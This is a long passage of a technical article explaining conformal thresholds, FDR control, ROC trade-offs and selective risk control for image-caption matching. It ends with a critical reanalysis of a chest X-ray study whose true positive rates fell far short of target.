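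Each group needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration pairs, and rare classes are the most likely to fall short. Even with enough pairs to meet this minimum, a class may not have a reliable rejection rate, because the Beta distribution applies within each class. If an engineer calibrates 1,000 classes at α = 0.05 with 19 images each, about 135 classes can be expected to have a true rejection rate above 10%. When the classes have similar distances, separate thresholds add this noise with little benefit.

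A guarantee for each individual image would be better still, but Angelopoulos and colleagues show that no useful rule can provide one without further assumptions. Suppose that images vary continuously, so that the exact same image never occurs twice, and that a rule admits the true caption of every image with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the distribution of the data. Then the rule must admit every caption for every image with probability at least 1 − α, including "a photo of a sparrow" for the tree. This is because the calibration data almost surely contain no copy of the tree image, so they can't be used to distinguish the real distribution from one in which this image occurs very rarely and "sparrow" is its correct caption. The guarantee must hold for that distribution too.

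A weaker guarantee limits wrong rejections to at most 5% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of matching queries. The user can get it by running the ordinary rule at α = 0.005. Even if all the wrong rejections fell in one such group, they would make up no more than 0.005/0.1, or 5%, of it. The user doesn't have to name the groups in advance. But the rule needs at least 199 calibration pairs instead of 19, and the higher threshold lets more false captions through.

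Groups can also arise from the way a system is used. Suppose an engineer applies the rule only when a classifier has low confidence in its answer. The rule then receives only the difficult images, whose true captions may have larger distances than average, so it can reject more than a share α of those captions. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest passing the calibration pairs through the same filter and computing the threshold from those that remain.

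### Checking many queries at once

With α = 0.05, a system that checks 20 matching queries will usually reject at least one of them. The probability that it admits all 20 is at least 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and approaches that figure as the calibration set grows. To admit all 20 with 95% probability, the user would have to lower α to about 0.0026, which requires about 390 calibration pairs.

Most users can tolerate a few false alarms if most flags are correct, but α does not guarantee that. Suppose 1,000 queries arrive, of which 950 have matching captions and 50 have false ones. At α = 0.05, the rule flags about 47 or 48 of the matching queries. If it also flags 40 of the false ones, more than half of its flags are mistakes. The false discovery rate (FDR) measures this problem as the expected share of flagged queries that actually match, with the share counted as zero if the system flags nothing.

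The standard way to control the FDR is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The user picks a target FDR, say 10%, and computes a p-value for each of the m queries in the batch. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest is at most r × 0.10/m. It then flags the r queries with the smallest p-values.

Suppose five of ten queries have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.034, 0.038 and 0.060, and the other five have p-values above 0.2. The limits, from the smallest p-value to the largest, are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10. The procedure finds the last p-value within its limit and flags that query and all those before it. Here the last is the fourth (0.038 against 0.04), so the procedure flags four queries, including the third, even though 0.034 is above its own limit of 0.03.

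The calibration set again has to be large enough, because no conformal p-value is smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration pairs. If a batch of 1,000 queries contains one obvious outlier, the procedure needs at least 9,999 calibration pairs to flag that query alone at a target of 10%. With 5,000 pairs, it cannot flag one query alone, and it can flag just two only if both have the smallest possible p-value. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that methods with an accurate model of the data may do better when outliers are few but extreme.

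Textbook treatments of Benjamini-Hochberg start with independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent because they share a calibration set. If the calibration distances happen to be small, every query's distance is larger relative to them, so all the p-values in the batch drop. For continuous scores, Bates and colleagues found that the p-values of any two matching queries have a correlation of exactly 1/(n + 2), which is only about 0.0002 with 5,000 calibration pairs.

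Such a small correlation can still add up over a large batch. Fisher's combination test is a common way to check whether a batch contains any outliers, for example whether a day's X-rays still resemble the calibration set. It adds up −2 log p over the batch and raises an alarm if the total is too large. The alarm threshold assumes that the p-values are independent. In a batch of m matching queries, however, the shared calibration set multiplies the variance of the total by about 1 + m/n, which makes extreme totals more common. If the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%. These figures are large-sample limits. Bates and colleagues also derive a correction that restores the intended average rate.

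The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs no such correction, because it still controls the FDR under a particular kind of positive dependence. Roughly, learning that one matching query has a larger p-value must never make small p-values more likely for the rest of the batch. Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values meet this condition. The FDR is then at most the target times the share of matching queries in the batch. If 90% of the queries match and the target is 10%, the FDR is at most 9%.

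Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook gives a short proof. It adds one matching query's distance to the n calibration distances. The rank of that distance among the n + 1 is random and independent of where the other queries' distances fall relative to the enlarged set. Suppose those positions stay fixed and the first query's p-value increases, so its distance moves down the ranking. Another query's p-value depends on how many calibration distances are at least as large as its own. Counting these means removing the first query from the enlarged set, which lowers the count only if the first query's distance is at least as large as the other's. This happens less often as the first query's distance moves down, so the other p-values can rise or stay the same, but never fall.

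The proof assumes that the matching queries are independent of one another and of the calibration data. Ten true captions for the same photograph would violate this assumption, since an unusual photograph could give all ten a large distance. The outliers may depend on each other in any way.

Like the basic guarantee, FDR control holds on average over calibration sets, and the adjusted p-values can again provide assurance for a single set. Bates and colleagues compared the two kinds of p-value on seven datasets of numerical records, with calibration sets of up to 2,000 and test batches containing 10% outliers. They set the target FDR to 20% and δ to 0.10, and used a variant of Benjamini-Hochberg that estimates the share of matching inputs and relaxes the limits accordingly. The table shows four of the datasets. Its middle columns give the 90th percentile of the FDR across calibration sets,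 which one set in ten exceeds.

| Dataset | FDR, 90th percentile, ordinary p-values | FDR, 90th percentile, adjusted p-values | Outliers caught, ordinary | Outliers caught, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Credit card fraud | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |

With ordinary p-values, the average FDR was close to or below 20% on all seven datasets, as the theory predicts, but an unlucky calibration set could push the FDR well above that. The adjustment brought the 90th percentile of the FDR down to about 20% or less. It barely reduced detections on the shuttle data, where the detector already caught nearly all the outliers, but it eliminated more than three quarters of the detections on the digits data.

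## How do true and false positive rates change with the error level?

Raising the error level α lowers the distance threshold, so the rule admits fewer matching and non-matching queries, and both the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) fall. The TPR is about 1 − α. The FPR depends on how much the distances of matching and non-matching queries overlap, which cannot be measured from a calibration set that contains only matching pairs.

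### Choosing a point on the ROC curve

Let F(t) be the share of matching queries with a distance of at most t, and G(t) the same share for non-matching queries. A rule with threshold t has a TPR of F(t) and an FPR of G(t), and plotting one against the other for every t gives the ROC curve. With a large calibration set, the conformal threshold is close to F⁻¹(1 − α), the distance that a share 1 − α of matching queries do not exceed. This gives

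TPR ≈ 1 − α

FPR ≈ G(F⁻¹(1 − α))

So α determines the point on the curve. The curve depends on F and G, which calibration does not change. If no point is acceptable, the user needs a different score.

Suppose distances are normally distributed with a mean of 0.60 for matching queries and 0.70 for non-matching queries, and a standard deviation of 0.05 for both. These invented distributions overlap a good deal but still give an AUROC of 92%, which is a good score for a detector. The means are two standard deviations apart, so the FPR is Φ(z − 2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α.

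| α | Threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.755 | 99.9% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 0.716 | 99% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 0.682 | 95% | 36% |
| 0.10 | 0.664 | 90% | 24% |
| 0.20 | 0.642 | 80% | 12% |

At α = 0.001 the rule is almost useless as a filter, since it admits 86% of the false captions. Raising α to 0.01 lowers the TPR by 0.9 percentage points and the FPR by 23. The trade-off gets worse as α grows. Raising α from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the TPR by five points and the FPR by about 12.

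Because the FPR changes so quickly when α is small, it varies a lot between calibration sets. In this example, at α = 0.05, the middle 95% of FPRs range from 24% to 55% across calibration sets of 100 pairs, and from about 34% to 38% across sets of 5,000 pairs.

No other rule based on the distance alone could beat this ROC curve. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, use the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the test that catches the most outliers at a given false-alarm rate. That test puts a threshold on the likelihood ratio, here the density of matching distances at the observed value divided by the density of non-matching ones. In the example, the ratio falls steadily as the distance grows, so a threshold on the ratio is equivalent to a threshold on the distance. This would still hold if the non-matching mean were 0.65 or 0.80. With several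 scores per query, though, Reehorst and Schniter show that the best test depends on how strongly the outliers shift each score, so no single test is best against all outliers. Even with a single distance, a threshold might not be optimal if non-matching distances were more spread out than matching ones.

### How many admitted queries are wrong

Someone using the system mostly cares about the queries that got through. The share of them that are wrong depends on the base rate π, the share of incoming queries that do not match:

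wrong share of admitted queries = π·FPR / (π·FPR + (1 − π)·TPR)

Suppose 1,000 queries arrive and 200 of them do not match. At α = 0.05, the rule admits 760 of the 800 matching queries and about 72 of the others, so 8.7% of the admitted queries do not match. That share would be 17.7% at α = 0.001 and 20% with no rule.

The same thresholds give very different results at other base rates:

| Base rate of non-matching queries | Wrong among admitted, α = 0.01 | Wrong among admitted, α = 0.05 | Wrong among admitted, α = 0.10 | Matching among flagged, α = 0.05 |
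|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 89% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 60% |
| 20% | 13.7% | 8.7% | 6.2% | 24% |
| 50% | 38.8% | 27.5% | 20.8% | 7% |

When false captions are rare, nearly all admitted captions are correct whatever α is, but most flags are false alarms, so the false discovery rate is high. When half the captions are false, flags are usually correct, but admitted captions are often false. Results from a balanced benchmark, with as many false captions as true ones, are therefore a poor guide to how a rule performs in a hospital where one caption in a hundred is wrong.

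### Choosing α from the costs

The conventional 0.05 has no special standing here. A better choice weighs the cost of rejecting a matching query, c_R, against the cost of admitting a non-matching one, c_A. The expected cost per query is

(1 − π)·c_R·α + π·c_A·FPR

Lowering the threshold a little rejects a few more matching queries, in proportion to the density f of matching distances at the threshold. It also stops a few more non-matching ones, in proportion to their density g. The cost is lowest where the two effects balance:

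g(q)/f(q) = (1 − π)·c_R / (π·c_A)

In the two-normal example with a base rate of 20%, the best α is about 0.045 if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, which is close to the conventional 0.05. If admitting a false caption is ten times as bad as rejecting a true one, the best α is about 0.29, with an FPR of 7%, and keeping α at 0.05 would double the expected loss. If rejecting a true caption is ten times as bad, the best α is about 0.002, and the rule admits 80% of the false captions. The base rate matters just as much. If the mistakes are equally bad but only 1% of queries are false, the best α is about 0.0005, and the rule is barely worth using.

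*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The model withholds its prediction when a conformal test finds that a patient's data look unlike the training data. The developers chose the reference examples for this test by maximising the F2 score, which penalises missed cases more heavily than false alarms, because missing a case of sepsis is much worse.

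This calculation requires labelled non-matching queries, since g cannot be estimated from the matching pairs. The user should also choose α on data separate from the calibration set. Otherwise the choice may depend on chance features of the calibration distances, and the basic guarantee, which assumes a fixed α, no longer strictly applies.

### Calibrating on non-matching queries

A user who has labelled non-matching queries can bound false admissions directly by calibrating on those queries instead of matching ones. The user computes the distances of m non-matching queries and chooses β, the largest acceptable FPR. The system then admits a new query only if its distance is strictly below the j-th smallest of the m distances, where j is (m + 1)β rounded down to a whole number. If j is zero, it admits nothing.

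If a new non-matching query is exchangeable with the m collected ones, the rule admits it with probability at most j/(m + 1) ≤ β, by the same rank argument as before.

In the two-normal example, β = 0.05 gives a threshold of 0.618. The user now controls the FPR instead of the TPR, so the rule admits 5% of non-matching queries but only 64% of matching ones.

The guarantee requires the false captions used for calibration to be exchangeable with those that arrive in use. This is harder to ensure for false captions than for matching ones, because a caption can fail to match an image in many different ways. The easiest way to produce false captions is to shuffle the captions of a photo collection, so that a picture of a kitchen gets a sentence about skiing. Suppose such pairs have a mean distance of 0.75, again with a standard deviation of 0.05. The threshold for β = 0.05 is then 0.668. Now suppose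 the false captions that arrive in use have just one wrong noun, like the motorcycle under the photograph of a bicycle, and a mean distance of 0.65 with the same standard deviation. The rule would accept 64% of them instead of the intended 5%.

If the false captions in use instead tend to have larger distances than the collected ones, the mismatch does no harm, because fewer of them pass than the bound allows. Calibrating on near misses, such as captions with one word changed, therefore makes sense, even though it lowers the TPR. The bound still does not cover a kind of false caption that fits better than the collected near misses. It also does not limit how many true captions are rejected. If true captions from a new source have larger distances, the rule can reject most of them while the FPR bound still holds.

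Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, used this kind of calibration with a vision-language-action model (VLA), which controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They trained a second model to reword the instruction while the robot works. Rewording often helps, but in some scenes it makes the robot fail more often. A predictor therefore estimates how much rewording will change the success rate, based on the first camera image and the original instruction. The system rewords the instruction only if this estimate is high enough. Rewording in a scene where it does harm is equivalent to a false admission.

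Without calibration, the system reworded whenever it predicted no loss. For the calibrated version, Jeong and colleagues collected scenes in which rewording had lowered the success rate and set the threshold near the 90th percentile of the predictions for those scenes, which corresponds to β = 0.10. In simulation, the FPR (the share of harmful cases in which the system reworded anyway) fell from 38.9% to 9.3%, while the TPR fell only from 70.2% to 67.8%. On a real robot arm, the FPR fell from 61.1% to 2.2% and the TPR from 100% to 99.6%.

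Meeting the bound on the FPR lowered the TPR only slightly because of the shape of this predictor's ROC curve. In the two-normal example, the same cut in FPR from 38.9% to 9.3% would lower the TPR from 96% to 75%. The benefit to the robot was also modest. Its success rate in simulation was 70.9% with constant rewording, 75.0% with the uncalibrated threshold and 76.0% with the calibrated one. The results for the FPR are more convincing evidence for the calibration itself. As the researchers varied the target from 5% to 40%, the FPR in simulation tracked it, on average over five random splits into calibration and test data. The calibration scenes contained the same kinds of change as the test scenes, such as extra objects and reworded tasks, and Jeong and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on this.

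### Deferring the queries in between

With both kinds of calibration data, a user can bound both errors at once, but the system then has to leave some queries undecided. In the two-normal example, the threshold for non-matching queries at 5% is 0.618 and the threshold for matching ones at 5% is 0.682. The system admits queries below 0.618 and rejects those above 0.682. It defers anything between the two, for instance to a human reviewer. About 31% of each group falls in this zone. For 1,000 queries with a base rate of 20%, the expected numbers are:

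| | Admitted | Deferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 matching queries | 511 | 249 | 40 |
| 200 non-matching queries | 10 | 62 | 128 |

Only 1.9% of the admitted queries are wrong, compared with 8.7% for the single threshold at α = 0.05. But someone has to review 311 queries, four fifths of which are fine.

The deferral zone grows quickly as the user lowers the error levels. It covers 14% of each group when both levels are 10%, and 62% when both are 1%. At about 16%, the two thresholds meet at 0.65 and the system can decide every query. A better score also shrinks the zone. If the group means were three standard deviations apart instead of two, only 4% of each group would need deferring with both error levels at 5%.

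This arrangement is class-conditional calibration with "match" and "non-match" as the two classes. A query is deferred when its prediction set contains both labels. Each bound needs its own exchangeability assumption, so an unfamiliar kind of false caption can still invalidate the bound at the lower threshold and pass without review.

### Using labelled outliers without depending on them

Labelled non-matching queries can also help the ordinary rule catch more outliers without weakening its guarantee for matching queries. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend choosing a score that separates clean data from the type of outlier the user expects. Perhaps the simplest way is to train a binary classifier on matching and non-matching queries and use its output as the score. The rule still computes its p-values from held-out matching pairs.

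This works less well than one might think. A binary classifier can in principle approximate the best possible score, but *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) notes that one-class classifiers, which learn only from in-distribution data, sometimes do better in practice. Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022), in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, found the same, especially when the data have many dimensions and outliers are scarce. Their method combines the two sources of information in four steps:

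1. Split both the matching and the non-matching queries into a training part and a calibration part. Train one model on the matching queries and another on the non-matching ones.
2. For a new query, compute the usual p-value, u₀, which is small if the query looks unlike the matching pairs. Compute a second p-value, u₁, which is small if the query looks unlike the known outliers.
3. Take the ratio r = u₀/u₁. A small ratio suggests an outlier.
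4. Compute the same ratio for each of the n matching calibration pairs. The final p-value is (1 + number of calibration ratios ≤ r)/(n + 1).

Suppose two queries both have u₀ = 0.08, so the ordinary rule admits both at α = 0.05. The first closely resembles the known false captions and has u₁ = 0.80, so its ratio is 0.10. The second looks nothing like them and has u₁ = 0.02, so its ratio is 4. If only 2 of 99 matching calibration pairs have a ratio of 0.10 or less, the first query gets a final p-value of 3/100, and the ratio-based rule rejects it. The same rule easily admits the second query because its ratio is much higher.

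Step 4 is necessary because the ratio's two parts come from the same query and depend on each other in unknown ways, so the ratio is not a p-value. Ranking the new ratio among those of matching pairs restores the guarantee, since a matching query's ratio is exchangeable with theirs. If the collected false captions are unrepresentative, the rule may catch fewer outliers than it would have without them, but it still rejects at most a fraction α of matching queries on average. The proof makes no assumption about the outliers, so the method offers no bound on false admissions.

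Liang, Sesia and Sun also derive a rough condition for when labelled outliers are worth using. Under simplifying assumptions and with large samples, the average u₁ of matching queries should be at most 1/ln(n₁ + 1), where n₁ is the number of labelled outliers. For 1,000 outliers, this limit is about 0.14. An uninformative outlier model would give matching queries an average u₁ of about 0.5, so the model must tell most matching queries from outliers. Users can check the condition on their own data.

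The engineer can also use the labelled outliers to choose between models. Liang, Sesia and Sun warn that keeping whichever model flags the most queries raises the rate of wrongful flags above α. They instead score each model by how well it separates the labelled outliers from a pool containing the matching calibration pairs and the new query. Because the selection treats every member of the pool alike, a new query that matches remains exchangeable with the calibration pairs, and the guarantee holds however many models the engineer tries.

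In the simulations, one-class models beat binary ones on 1,000-dimensional data, while binary models tended to do better on data from another distribution. The combined method was competitive in both cases, which is its main advantage for users who cannot know in advance which type of model will work.

### Limiting the risk among admitted queries

Most users would want to control the 8.7% figure in the earlier example, but neither α nor β does. Selective prediction addresses this problem by using a model's output only when the output seems reliable, with a guarantee that applies to the errors among the outputs used.

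Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, give each case a risk L between 0 and 1, which the system cannot observe when it decides. For a caption, L could be 1 if it is false and 0 if it is true. They define two quantities that a user might want to limit:

- The marginal deployment risk is the expected value of L for a new case, counting it as zero if the system withholds the output. For captions it equals π·FPR, or 7.2% in the example at α = 0.05.
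- The selective deployment risk is the expected average of L over the admitted cases in a batch, counting it as zero if the system admits none. For a large batch in the example it is about 8.7%.

The marginal version suits a user who can tolerate a fixed number of errors. The marginal risk can be low because the system admits very little, even if much of what it admits is wrong. The selective version limits the risk per admitted case.

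Calibration requires n labelled cases drawn from the same stream as the new ones, with matching and non-matching queries mixed in their natural proportions. To keep the marginal risk at or below a target a, the system admits a query with distance s only if

(1 + total risk of calibration cases with distance ≤ s) / (n + 1) ≤ a

For example, with 999 labelled queries and a target of 2%, the system admits a new query if at most 19 non-matching calibration queries have distances no larger than its own. If 20% of queries are non-matching and the distances follow the two-normal example, this admits about 10% of non-matching queries and 76% of matching ones.

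Bai and Jin prove the bound using e-values, which are non-negative numbers that measure evidence through their average instead of their rank. They construct an e-value E for the new case so that the expected value of L·E is at most 1, and admit the case only if E is at least 1/a. For any admitted case, a·E is at least 1, so L is at most a·L·E. Averaging over all cases therefore gives a marginal risk of at most a. To construct E, they first treat L as known and take the new case's share of the total risk among all n + 1 cases that pass a common threshold. By exchangeability, the expected share is at most 1/(n + 1), so multiplying the share by n + 1 gives a product with an expected value of at most 1. Removing the factor L from this product leaves E. Because L is unknown, they use the smallest E over all values of L between 0 and 1.

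To control the selective risk, the method computes a related e-value for each query in the batch and applies a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to these values. In the two-normal example with a base rate of 20%, keeping the selective risk at 5% would require a threshold of about 0.654. The system would then admit 86% of matching queries and 18% of non-matching ones.

This guarantee depends on the base rate, unlike the bounds on the TPR and FPR. If the share of false captions rose from 20% to 50% and nothing else changed, the share of admitted queries that are wrong would rise from 5% to 17% at the same threshold, while the TPR and FPR would stay the same.

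The risk can be graded, which matters when the output is a long text. A language model's report on a medical image, for example, may get most findings right and miss one. In earlier work from 2024, Gui and colleagues used a program called CheXbert to extract the findings from the model's report and an expert's, then assigned a risk of 1 if the findings differed and 0 otherwise. Bai and Jin allow intermediate values, such as the number of key findings on which the two reports differ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. One of their applications uses the method to decide which AI-written radiology reports to release. The calibration set consists of images with both a model's report and an expert's. A new image has no expert report, so the system relies on a score that predicts the risk.

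The bound holds even if the score predicts the risk badly, but the system may then withhold nearly every report. Bai and Jin show that, if all reports are equally valuable, the best score for large samples ranks cases by expected risk. If some are more valuable, the best score for limiting marginal risk ranks cases by expected risk divided by expected value. Graded risk is averaged across reports, so ten released reports with a risk of 0.1 each count the same as nine perfect reports and one that is entirely wrong.

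## What happened when the rule was tested on chest X-rays?

Kumar and colleagues tested the rule on chest X-rays in the same 2022 paper that proposed it for CLIP-style models. The rule rejected far more matching queries than the error level allows. At α = 0.10, the TPR should be at least 90%, but it ranged from 10% to 43%, depending on the condition and the model. The most likely cause is that the threshold came from radiologists' reports, while the queries were short captions naming a single condition.

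### How the test worked

The images came from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. Kumar and colleagues used 243,324 frontal images. They trained their models on 72% of these, used 8% to pick the best version of each model, and kept 10% for calibration and 10% for testing.

A radiology report usually has a findings section, which describes the image in detail, and an impression, which gives the radiologist's conclusion. The researchers trained two CLIP-style models, a full-report model on both sections joined together and an impressions-only model on the impression alone. Both started from a text encoder that other researchers had trained on X-ray reports.

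The queries covered four conditions: cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), edema (here, fluid in the lungs), consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Each condition had one to five short captions, such as "Cardiomegaly is present." or "The heart shadow is enlarged." Kumar and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each condition's captions and rescaled the average to length 1 to get one query embedding per condition. A query matched an image if the dataset's labels listed the condition for that image.

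The researchers computed the cosine distance between each calibration image and its own report. They drew 5,000 of these distances at random, used them to set a threshold for each of four error levels, and applied the thresholds to the test queries. They repeated this 100 times. The table gives the average TPR and FPR in percent.

| Condition and model | α = 0.001 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 |
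|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TPR the rule should reach* | *99.9* | *99* | *95* | *90* |
| Cardiomegaly, full-report | 60.7 / 22.5 | 42.1 / 11.1 | 26.7 / 4.3 | 19.6 / 2.5 |
| Cardiomegaly, impressions-only | 79.6 / 48.0 | 54.1 / 20.8 | 36.5 / 9.2 | 28.4 / 5.7 |
| Edema, full-report | 68.3 / 35.1 | 48.4 / 19.3 | 30.2 / 8.8 | 22.1 / 5.4 |
| Edema, impressions-only | 97.0 / 71.5 | 79.6 / 39.7 | 55.7 / 19.0 | 43.0 / 11.4 |
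| Consolidation, full-report | 48.4 / 26.6 | 26.4 / 8.8 | 14.6 / 2.5 | 10.4 / 1.3 |
| Consolidation, impressions-only | 69.8 / 23.4 | 43.1 / 6.6 | 23.4 / 2.0 | 16.9 / 0.7 |
| Pleural effusion, full-report | 92.8 / 67.8 | 75.3 / 30.9 | 48.6 / 9.2 | 32.9 / 3.9 |
| Pleural effusion, impressions-only | 98.6 / 96.7 | 84.4 / 54.3 | 50.0 / 11.0 | 29.9 / 4.4 |

All 32 TPRs are below their targets. The closest is 98.6%, for pleural effusion at α = 0.001, but at that setting the rule also admitted 96.7% of the non-matching queries. At α = 0.10, the same model admitted only 4.4% of non-matching queries but rejected 70% of the matching ones.

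An unlucky calibration set cannot explain shortfalls this large. With 5,000 exchangeable scores, the TPR at α = 0.10 would vary across calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points.

The results varied a good deal at α = 0.001, where the threshold is roughly the fifth-largest of 5,000 distances. The TPR for consolidation with the impressions-only model was 69.8% ± 6.1 points across the 100 draws. The threshold fell in the middle of the label captions' distances, so a small change in the threshold changed the decision for many of them. If the label captions had behaved like the reports, the variation would have been about 0.05 points, because only about one matching query in a thousand would have been beyond the threshold.

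### What the paper means by controlling the TPR

Kumar and colleagues write that the rule admits true positives with probability α, and they refer to an advertised TPR of α, but they cannot have meant this. If the TPR were supposed to equal α, the worst result in the table, 10.4% for consolidation at α = 0.10, would be almost exactly right, and 98.6% at α = 0.001 would be far too high. They also say that the impressions-only model comes closer to the correct error rate, which makes sense only if a high TPR is good.

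The paper cites *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* for the guarantee. There, α limits the share of clean inputs that the rule flags, so the target TPR is at least 1 − α. The paper's statement that low scores mark outliers is a similar slip, as explained earlier, and neither affects the numbers.

### Why the thresholds were too strict

The calibration texts were detailed reports, while the query texts were short captions such as "Cardiomegaly is present." Kumar and colleagues print an example report that rules out effusion, consolidation and edema, describes an enlarged heart and a winding aorta, and mentions a shoulder replacement, a worn joint and surgical clips. Such a report has many details in common with its image, whereas the short caption has only one. Since the models learned to match images with reports, a true short caption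 can easily have a larger distance from its image than a report does.

In the notation used earlier, the threshold is F⁻¹(1 − α), where F describes the distances of the calibration pairs. If H(t) is the share of true label captions with a distance of at most t, the TPR is

TPR ≈ H(F⁻¹(1 − α))

The true positive rate (TPR) equals 1 − α only if H and F agree at the threshold. For pleural effusion, the TPR was 50% with the impressions-only model at α = 0.05, so about half of the true effusion captions matched their images worse than 95% of the reports matched theirs.

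A rough estimate of the shift assumes that distances for reports and label captions are both normally distributed with the same spread. At all four error levels, the full-report model's TPRs for pleural effusion then imply that the label captions' distances were on average 1.6 to 1.7 standard deviations larger than the reports'. For consolidation, the shift would be 2.5 to 3.1 standard deviations.

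In their conference poster, Kumar and colleagues themselves attribute the problem to an exchangeability violation in the test captions. They think the impressions-only model did better because an impression is short and, like the label captions, states the patient's condition.

Other researchers have noticed the same mismatch while trying to make X-ray models more accurate. Lai, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *CARZero*, point out that a report tends to cover several findings, diseases and locations. They used a language model to add sentences of the form "There is [disease]" to the training reports, and used the same wording for their queries. *RadZero* (2025) notes that a single embedding of a report often fails to capture its complexity, and trains on short sentences that each state one finding. Neither paper tests conformal thresholds, but both support the view that reports and label captions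 are different kinds of text to these models.

### Other differences between calibration and test

The mix of images changed along with the wording. The calibration set contained all kinds of frontal X-rays, including normal ones, while the TPR for edema was measured only on images with edema. If these images tend to match their texts less closely than normal images do, the TPR for edema would fall short of the target even with real reports as queries. The marginal guarantee would allow this. Kumar and colleagues did not measure the TPR of held-out reports by condition, which would have shown how much of the shortfall came from the images.

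Averaging the captions was another difference, but it probably made the shortfall smaller. If each caption embedding has length 1, the cosine of an image with the averaged and rescaled embedding is

(average of the separate cosines) / (length of the averaged embedding)

The averaged embedding has a length below 1 unless all the captions have the same embedding. Cosine similarity divides by this length, so a positive cosine goes up. For example, if four captions each have a cosine of 0.30 with the image and 0.80 with one another, the length is 0.92 and the combined cosine is about 0.33, which lowers the distance from 0.70 to 0.67. Consolidation had only one caption, so averaging could not lower its distance, and it had the lowest TPR with both models at every error level.

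That single caption reads "Dense white area of right lung indicative of consolidation." It is false for a patient with consolidation only in the left lung, yet the test counts it as a matching query. The edema captions have a milder version of this problem, since one describes mild edema and another moderate edema, and the query embedding averages them with three others. Some of the "matching" queries may therefore have been rejected correctly.

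The labels contain errors too. Software derived MIMIC-CXR's labels from the reports, and a report can disagree with its image. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) found significant disagreement between the labels radiologists gave to chest X-rays and those they gave to the corresponding reports. Wrong labels can lower the measured TPR, but they can hardly account for most of the gap. The best TPR at α = 0.10 was 43.0%, for edema. If the rule admitted 90% of the true edema images, and admitted wrongly labelled ones at the measured FPR of 11.4%, about 60% of the edema labels would have to be wrong to produce that TPR.

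Errors in the reports themselves would have had the opposite effect. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026), expert readers compared 97 original reports with their X-rays and rated 30 of the reports inadmissible under the study's criteria. A calibration set of real reports may therefore contain many poor matches. If these have larger distances than the rest, they raise the threshold and let more queries through, so cleaner reports might have produced even lower TPRs.

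### Results for images with a single finding

Many test images showed several conditions, but each query described only one. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis on what they call pure labels, whereas the main analysis used mixed labels. They report that TPRs were generally better with pure labels. The table compares the two analyses at α = 0.10, with TPR and FPR in percent.

| Condition | Full-report, mixed | Full-report, pure | Impressions-only, mixed | Impressions-only, pure |
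|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 19.6 / 2.5 | 22.6 / 2.5 | 28.4 / 5.7 | 43.9 / 5.7 |
| Edema | 22.1 / 5.4 | 30.7 / 5.4 | 43.0 / 11.4 | 57.2 / 11.4 |
| Consolidation | 10.4 / 1.3 | 7.3 / 1.3 | 16.9 / 0.7 | 12.9 / 0.6 |
| Pleural effusion | 32.9 / 3.9 | 30.8 / 3.8 | 29.9 / 4.4 | 35.4 / 4.4 |

Across all four error levels, the TPR rose in 19 of 32 comparisons and fell in 13, so "generally" somewhat overstates how often it rose. It always rose for cardiomegaly and edema, but always fell for consolidation, by as much as 12 points. It also fell for pleural effusion with the full-report model. Every TPR was still below its target.

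What changed between the two analyses is also unclear. According to the paper's main text, the researchers changed the calibration by taking the distances of captions with a single condition and comparing them with the original distances. That would be a sensible fix, since a report on one condition is more like a label caption. But a new calibration set would move the threshold, and a threshold loose enough to raise the TPR for edema from 43% to 57% should also admit more non-matching queries, yet the FPR stayed at 11.4%. At error levels of 0.01 and above, no FPR in the study changed by more than half a percentage point, while some TPRs rose by more than 15 points.

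The numbers make more sense if the researchers kept the same threshold and narrowed the matching test queries to images with a single condition. Kumar and colleagues say on their poster that images with a single diagnosis came closer to the guarantee than images with several, and the paper's discussion also mentions additional findings in the test samples. If they did this, the improvement shows that cardiomegaly and edema are easier to match when they appear alone, and calibrating on single-condition reports remains untested.

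### The advantage of training on impressions

The impressions-only model had a higher TPR than the full-report model in 15 of the 16 comparisons with mixed labels. The exception was pleural effusion at α = 0.10, where its TPR was 29.9% and the full-report model's was 32.9%. The impressions-only model also had a higher FPR for every condition except consolidation, so part of its advantage may come from a looser threshold rather than a better model.

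Comparing the two models at similar FPRs separates these explanations. For edema, at an FPR of about 19%, the impressions-only model admitted 55.7% of matching queries and the full-report model admitted 48.4%. The gap was larger for consolidation, where the impressions-only model admitted 43.1% at an FPR of 6.6% and the full-report model admitted 26.4% at an FPR of 8.8%. So for these two conditions, training on impressions helped the model tell true captions from false ones.

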